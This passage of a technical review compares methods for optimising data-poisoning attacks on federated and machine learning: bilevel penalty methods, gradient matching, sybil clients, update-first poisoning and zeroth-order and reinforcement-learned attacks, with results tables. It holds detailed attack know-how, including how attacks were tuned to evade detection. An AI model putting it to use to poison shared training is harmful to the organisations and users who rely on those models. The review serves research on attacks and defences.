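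Hu and colleagues consider differentiating through the fine-tuning intractable, so they apply BOME to a smaller problem. The leader chooses the parameters of a harmful world model, and the follower is the policy that would do best if that model were accurate. The attacker wants this policy to earn a low return in the real environment, and its objective includes a penalty if the harmful model's predictions stray too far from reality. After BOME finds a target model, they use gradient matching to produce data that push the victim's model towards it.

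In the main tests, the attacker could alter 10 per cent of 5,000 recorded transitions and knew the victim's model. The table shows the agent's average return on four simulated control tasks, where a lower return means more damage. The last column gives results for a version of the attack that uses random perturbations instead of BOME's target.

| Task | No attack | Target model installed directly | Poisoned data | Poisoned data, random version |
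|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 307 | 775 | 826 |
| Dog running | 637 | 270 | 478 | 607 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 389 | 806 | 830 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,464 | 1,641 | 1,476 |

BOME found very harmful models, but the poisoned data reproduced only 7 to 45 per cent of the damage on these tasks. On the pushing task, the random version did more harm. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, because these settings favoured data that were hard to detect, and the attack did more damage when Hu and colleagues relaxed that requirement. They also point out that the first stage does not account for how easily data can produce the model it selects. Solving the full nested problem would account for this, so splitting it into two stages saves computation but weakens the attack.

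### Losses with corners

Most analyses of penalty methods assume a strongly convex training loss. Some allow a nonconvex loss but require it to be smooth and to grow at a minimum rate around its global minimisers for every value of the leader's variable. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, study convex training losses that may have corners or several minimisers. An example is regression with a penalty on each coefficient's absolute value, which has a corner at zero.

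Their method still uses the Hessian. It keeps the linear system of implicit differentiation and changes the training loss so that the system has a solution. It adds a small squared penalty, which guarantees a single minimiser, and smooths the loss where it has corners. Both changes shrink as the algorithm proceeds, so its answer approaches a solution of the original problem under suitable local conditions. Because the derivative can still fail to exist at isolated points, the algorithm computes it at several random points nearby and combines the results into one direction.

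Solla and Royset tested this on a poisoning problem with synthetic data. The attacker changes the target values of 100 training examples, but not their 50 features, to maximise the error of a linear regression on a validation set it knows. The vector of changes can be at most about 17 per cent as long as the vector of target values. The table gives averages over five datasets.

| Attack | Validation error | Test error | Seconds |
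|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.48 | not reported | – |
| Best of 2,000 random attacks | 11.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Solla and Royset's method, 101 gradients per step | 16.8 | 13.4 | 34.3 |
| Solla and Royset's method, 5 gradients per step | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

The attack roughly doubled the validation error and easily beat random search. The convergence theorem requires more gradients per step than there are variables to optimise, here at least 101, but five worked just as well and took a twelfth of the time. The regression also had a fixed squared penalty that made its loss strongly convex, so the experiment tests how the method handles non-differentiable points but not multiple minimisers. The attacker could alter every training example, so the results indicate how well the method optimises rather than how much damage a few clients could do.

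### Choosing between the methods

The main trade-offs are as follows.

| Method | Source of bias | Memory | Requirements for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short unroll | Misses most of the response in flat directions | One model per unrolled step | Differentiable steps |
| Reversed training | Rounding errors grow going backwards | Little more than one model | Steps that can be undone |
| Whole run with REPLAY | None, if the victim trains in the same way | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | Repeatable training that responds smoothly to the data |
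| BOME | Finite penalty and unfinished inner training | A few vectors the size of the model | Smooth loss and the PL condition, at least locally |
| Solla and Royset's method | Added smoothing, which shrinks over time | The linear system for the inner problem | Convex loss |

For a neural network, REPLAY follows the actual training run most closely and BOME takes the least computation per update, but neither removes the main obstacle for a malicious client, which is its lack of information about the honest clients. Replaying a federated run requires every honest client's local steps and the server's choice of clients in each round. BOME needs less information because the server sends out the current shared model and only the poison's own loss depends on $x$. But it also needs the displaced model, and finding that model requires gradients of the loss on the honest clients' data. A client could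 use its own data instead, but when data are non-IID, it would risk getting a wrong direction, as with implicit differentiation.

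## Can poisoned data be optimised without differentiating through training?

An attacker can avoid differentiating through training by judging poisoned data on something easier to calculate than the effect of retraining, such as the gradient the data produce at a single model. The attacker can also choose a harmful update first and then find data that produce it, or try different poisoned data and keep whatever does the most damage. These methods need fewer derivatives, and some need no access to the honest clients' data.

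### Gradient matching

Gradient descent changes a model only through the gradients of the training data. Let $a(w)$ be a loss that the attacker wants to be low, such as the model's loss on one chosen image paired with the wrong label. If the learner takes a step of size $\beta$, this loss changes by approximately

$$a(w-\beta\nabla_w f)-a(w)\approx-\beta\,\nabla a\cdot\nabla_w f .$$

The step therefore helps the attacker if the training gradient and the gradient of $a$ point in broadly the same direction.

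The attacker cannot change the gradient of the clean data, but it can change the gradient of the poison. Ideally the poison's gradient would equal $\nabla a$ throughout training. The lengths of gradients vary too much for this, so Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, match only the direction. With $g_p(x,w)$ for the gradient of the loss on the poison, they minimise

$$B(x,w)=1-\frac{\nabla a(w)\cdot g_p(x,w)}{\|\nabla a(w)\|\,\|g_p(x,w)\|}.$$

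The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The attacker keeps the parameters $w$ fixed at those of a model trained on clean data. This removes the inner problem, because the attacker never retrains the model while adjusting the poison. Each step requires only the derivative of $g_p$ with respect to the poison, and the attacker does not need the rest of the training set.

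Apart from the effect of dividing by the lengths, gradient matching uses the hypergradient without its inverse Hessian. To increase the product $\nabla a\cdot g_p$, the attacker moves the poison along $\nabla_{xw}f\,\nabla a$, whereas the hypergradient would move it along $\nabla_{xw}f\,(\nabla_{ww}f)^{-1}\nabla a$. In the earlier two-parameter example, where one parameter had a curvature of only 0.01, the true gradient was −0.9. Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives +0.09, which has the wrong sign.

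### When alignment does not predict the trained model

Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every training step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Suppose $\nabla a$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between $\nabla a$ and the whole training gradient. Then $a$ falls whenever

$$\beta M<2\cos\varphi\,\frac{\|\nabla a\|}{\|\nabla_w f\|}.$$

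(The paper has the ratio of lengths inverted.) This condition involves the gradient of all the training data, but the attacker aligns only the gradient of the poisoned data.

They also conclude that training reaches a stationary point of $a$ if the cosine stays above some positive number. This does not follow, because training can converge elsewhere. Suppose the learner minimises $\tfrac12w^2$ and the attacker wants $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$ to be low. Starting from $w=1$ with a step size of 0.5, the model moves to 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards 0. Both gradients are positive at every step, so the cosine is always 1. The attacker's loss falls from 2 towards 0.5, but its slope at $w=0$ is still 1, and its minimum is at $w=-1$.

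The cosine also doesn't measure how strongly the poison moves the model. In the one-number example, where the attacker wants to raise the target client's loss, every negative value of $x$ is perfectly aligned at the clean model $w=0$. But $x=-0.1$ raises the loss only from 0.500 to 0.509, while $x=-2$ raises it to 0.698.

Poison that is well aligned at the clean model may lose that alignment as the parameters change. Geiping and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine stayed positive throughout training with poison, but turned negative after the first phase without it. In this case, alignment at one set of parameters carried over to others.

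Poison made with one architecture worked less well against others. In each of a benchmark's 100 cases, the attacker could slightly alter 1 per cent of the training images to make a newly trained model misclassify one particular image. Poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 per cent of cases against a ResNet-18, 36 per cent against a MobileNet-V2 and 8 per cent against a VGG11. Using models of all three types to make the poison raised the success rate against the VGG11 to 35 per cent.

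The main advantage of gradient matching is speed. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet, which has over a million images, in less than four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days. But their attack aimed to change the prediction for one image, which is a much smaller task than lowering a model's overall accuracy, and the results do not show that gradient matching can lower overall accuracy.

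### Gradient matching in a federation

A malicious client can match gradients at the current shared model, which clients are about to train. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in an attack that makes the model mistake one class of images for another. The outer objective is the loss on target-class images with the wrong label plus the loss on all other images with their correct labels. The inner problem is ordinary training on altered images.

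Zhu and colleagues then replace the outer gradient with a direction that is easier to obtain. The malicious clients train a target model $w^{\text{tar}}$ on their own data with the target class relabelled. The attacker chooses poison to minimise

$$1-\frac{(w^t-w^{\text{tar}})\cdot g_p(x,w^t)}{\|w^t-w^{\text{tar}}\|\,\|g_p(x,w^t)\|}.$$

A gradient descent step with gradient $w^t-w^{\text{tar}}$ moves the shared model $w^t$ straight towards the target model $w^{\text{tar}}$. The paper's pseudocode reverses this difference, presumably a misprint, since that would push the shared model away. When data are non-IID, some malicious clients may have no images of the target class. One version of the attack therefore averages the target models of all malicious clients, and another trains a joint target model before federated learning begins.

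The tests had 50 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each malicious client created five fake clients (sybils) and gave them poisoned images to train on. All clients took part in every round, the server used plain averaging, and the attack ran for the last 50 rounds. With strongly non-IID data, the final model gave the attacker's label to 92.4 per cent of target images on MNIST, 80.4 per cent on Fashion MNIST and 63.7 per cent on CIFAR-10.

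A simpler version, which used a target model from a single client and ignored the other classes, had a higher success rate than the full method, by 12 percentage points on Fashion MNIST and 34 on CIFAR-10. However, it did more harm to the other classes, where Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy was 7.6 to 17.3 points higher with the full method across the three datasets.

It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to gradient matching. The attacker had 100 fake clients against 30 honest ones. The paper's formula weights clients by how much data they hold, which would reduce the fake clients' influence, since each altered only 32 images. The formulation limits how much each image may change, but the tests removed that limit. Zhu and colleagues did not test fake clients that simply trained on relabelled images, which would have shown whether optimising the poison was worthwhile.

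### Choosing the update before the data

An attacker who can send any update has an easier optimisation problem, because the update affects the shared model directly, without any training in between. A data poisoner could solve this easier problem first and then look for data that produce the chosen update. The equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues gives conditions under which an attacker who can only poison data can achieve as much as one who can send any update.

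The theorem applies to personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and all clients share a model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n\big[L_n(\theta_n,D_n)+R(\rho,\theta_n)\big],$$

where $R$ is a penalty on the distance between the two models, such as $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$. Each client sends the server the gradient of its own penalty with respect to $\rho$.

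The theorem has four conditions:

- The clients' losses are convex.
- The server's step size is constant.
- The penalty is the distance, the squared distance or a smoothed version of the distance.
- Learning is "locally PAC*". PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that a client who labels enough examples according to a preferred model will, with high probability, end up with a personal model as close to it as desired, whatever data the others provide.

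Under these conditions, a client can drive the shared model to a target $\theta^\dagger$ by sending a converging sequence of gradients if and only if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, it can choose a dataset that brings the shared model within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\dagger$.

The proof uses a fake personal model as an intermediate step. Once the attacker's gradients have converged, some fixed personal model has a penalty with nearly the same gradient, so reporting that model has nearly the same effect. The attacker then labels many examples using the fake model. By the PAC* condition, training on these examples approximately recovers the fake model, so the shared model ends up nearly the same as under the gradient attack. Conversely, the attacker can report whatever personal model a poisoned dataset would produce, so a gradient attack can achieve any result that data poisoning can.

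For instance, suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the shared model to be 1. With the squared penalty, the shared model is the average of the ten personal models, so the attacker's personal model must be 10. In a linear regression with one feature $q$, the attacker can produce this model from many examples labelled $10q$, which it can find without differentiating through anyone's training.

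Such an attack can require extreme or plentiful data. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a single data point is enough, but its features grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so an outlier filter could easily catch it. An attack with features of ordinary size needs on the order of $N^2$ data points.

The experiment used a linear classifier on MNIST, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. With the squared penalty, 2,000 poisoned examples were enough when their pixel values could fall outside the valid range, but many more were needed when they could not. Replacing the squared penalty with the plain distance stopped the gradient attack, because the plain distance limits the length of the gradient any client can send. The equivalence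 still holds with that penalty, but both attacks are weaker.

The attacker needs little information. It can work out the other clients' total gradient by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the shared model, and then assume that this total will be similar in the next round. This works when the server adds up everyone's gradients. The estimate is less reliable if the server picks clients at random or uses a robust aggregation rule.

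The theorem also implies that known limits on defences against malicious gradients apply to defences against poisoned data. If $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the average of the honest clients' preferred models than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With 10 malicious clients among 100, this limit is about 11 per cent of the largest disagreement. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no algorithm can give any guarantee of this form.

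Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so data labelled by a network cannot identify a unique set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the theorem applies if clients train only the last layer of a pretrained network.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) extended the approach experimentally to nonconvex networks. The attacker chooses a malicious gradient, then finds examples that produce it using gradient inversion, which was originally used to reconstruct private data from gradients. In what the paper describes as a worst-case scenario, as little as 1 per cent poison reduced a network's performance to random guessing. TGDA and REPLAY did far less damage with 2.5 to 3 per cent.

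A gradient depends on the current model as well as on the data, so the comparison with those attacks needs care. Examples that produce a malicious gradient at one training step may produce a harmless one a few steps later. An attacker who can replace its data during training is therefore much stronger than one who must choose a fixed dataset in advance. A malicious client in a federated system may be able to do this, since it receives the shared model whenever the server selects it, but someone who can only plant data on a device cannot.

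### Estimating the gradient from losses

Zeroth-order methods use only the values of a function, not its derivatives. To estimate the gradient of $h(x)$, where $x$ contains $d$ numbers, the attacker picks $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, changes $x$ by a small amount $\mu$ in each direction, and computes

$$\hat\nabla h(x)=\frac{d}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{h(x+\mu u_i)-h(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

The factor $d$ is necessary because a random direction captures, on average, only a share $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length.

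The estimate is slightly biased because its average is the gradient of a smoothed version of $h$, whose value at $x$ is the average of $h$ over a ball of radius $\mu$ around $x$. If the gradient of $h$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, the bias is at most $M\mu$. In the one-number example at $x=2$ with $\mu=0.1$, the two possible directions give estimates of −0.0740 and −0.0748. Their average, −0.0744, equals the true gradient because the loss is quadratic.

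Noise is a bigger problem. If $h$ is linear with gradient $g$, the expected squared error of the estimate is $(d-1)\|g\|^2/q$. In their MNIST attack, Lu and colleagues chose close to a million numbers. Even with one direction per number, the typical error would be as large as the gradient. If $h$ is the attacker's loss after retraining, each direction also requires retraining the model, so random directions do not avoid the million retrainings.

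*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining by changing the objective. Its algorithm, ZO-Min-Max, alternates one estimated step for the attacker with one for the learner. Both players use the same training loss, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with the model held fixed. This would fail in the standard poisoning problem, where the clean loss changes only when the model does. ZO-Min-Max solves the zero-sum problem, which also rewards the attacker for a high loss on the poison itself.

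They tested the algorithm on logistic regression with 15 per cent of the training examples poisoned. The attacker added the same vector to every poisoned example. After 50,000 iterations, accuracy had fallen from 94 per cent to below 70 per cent, close to the result with exact gradients. Each gradient estimate used 5 random directions and 100 examples, so the two players together evaluated the loss on single examples about 60 million times.

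The theory predicts that the algorithm will stop short of a stationary point. Liu and colleagues prove that a squared measure of its distance from one is of order

$$\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq$$

after $T$ iterations with $b$ examples per estimate. More iterations shrink only the first term, so the attacker also needs more examples and more directions. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks.

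Liu and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing neither the training objective nor the clean data. But the attacker still needs the training loss for each combination of poison and parameters it tries, so someone must evaluate that loss on the clean data. A federated server does not normally do this, and a client can evaluate the loss only on its own data.

Zhang, Xu and Dai (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Primal-Dual Alternating Projection Gradient Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, avoid the noise of random directions by changing one coordinate at a time by a small amount $\mu$. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$, the error of their estimate over $d$ variables is at most $\tfrac12M\mu\sqrt d$. The attacker can make this error arbitrarily small, apart from rounding error, by reducing $\mu$. However, each estimate takes $d+1$ evaluations of the loss. For a loss that is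 convex in the model's parameters, their method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point, and the total number of evaluations also grows in proportion to $d$.

The method also allows linear constraints that involve both players' variables, but it is unclear what such a constraint would mean in poisoning, because an attacker cannot restrict the learner's parameters. In a test on logistic regression with 1,000 synthetic examples of 100 features each and 10 per cent poison, the method performed about as well as three methods that use exact gradients. This problem, too, is zero-sum, so the result shows that the method can replace exact gradients on a small problem but does not show that it finds the most damaging poison.

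### Attack policies learned over many rounds

The methods above choose poison for a particular model or dataset. Reinforcement learning instead optimises a policy that determines the malicious clients' actions in each round from the current shared model. The attacker maximises total reward over many rounds rather than the damage in the next one. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li et al., 2022) proposed such an attack, and *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applied the idea to backdoors.

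Looking more than one round ahead can matter a great deal when the training loss is nonconvex. For example, the earlier loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$ has minima at −1 and 1. If an attack pushes the model from 1 to 0.05, the target client's loss rises to 0.45, but honest training then returns the model to 1 and the loss to 0. If the attack instead pushes the model to −0.05, the loss first rises to 0.55, and honest training then carries the model to −1 and the loss to 2. An attacker who considered only the next round would see little difference between the two attacks.

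The attacker learns from the rewards of randomly chosen actions, as in the policy gradients of the meta-Stackelberg game, so it does not need the derivative of the server's rule. In the earlier example with one coordinate, the median was 2.8 when the malicious client sent 10 and 2.4 when it sent 2.4. The median's derivative at 10 is zero, but if the client sends 2.4 with probability $p$ and 10 otherwise, the expected median is $2.8-0.4p$, which has a slope of −0.4 in $p$. An attacker who wants a low median can therefore learn to send 2.4 more often.

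Learning such a policy takes many complete training runs, and an attacker cannot repeat a real federation's training at will. The 2022 framework is model-based, meaning the attacker trains the policy on a model of its environment. In federated learning, this model has to imitate the honest clients' data and the server's rule. Errors in imitating either can produce a policy that works in simulation but not against the real system.

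*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) describes reinforcement-learned attacks as strong baselines for both model poisoning and backdoors, and suggests that a defence that withstands them may also withstand weaker attacks. But a learned policy may not be the strongest attack, because training can stop at a local optimum and the policy is limited to the actions its designer allowed. These attacks also usually alter the model updates directly, whereas a policy limited to poisoned data would have to influence them through a client's local training and could be weaker.

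### Information and accuracy

The methods differ in what they require the attacker to know and in where their errors come from.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | A trained or current model and the direction in which to move it | Ignores curvature and later changes in the model |
| Update first, then data | The current model, a target and an estimate of the other clients' gradients | For networks, the data may match the update at only one model |
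| Random directions | The loss for any poison it tries | Noise that grows with the number of variables |
| One coordinate at a time | The loss for a change to each variable | Small bias, but many evaluations |
| Learned policy | A simulation of the clients and the server | Differences between the simulation and the real system |

Gradient matching and choosing the update before the data suit a malicious client best, because the server already sends it the shared model. Both can fail under robust aggregation, because the server may discard the update even if the data produces it exactly as intended. A learned policy can account for the server's aggregation rule, but only if the attacker can simulate the honest clients well enough to predict which updates the server will accept.
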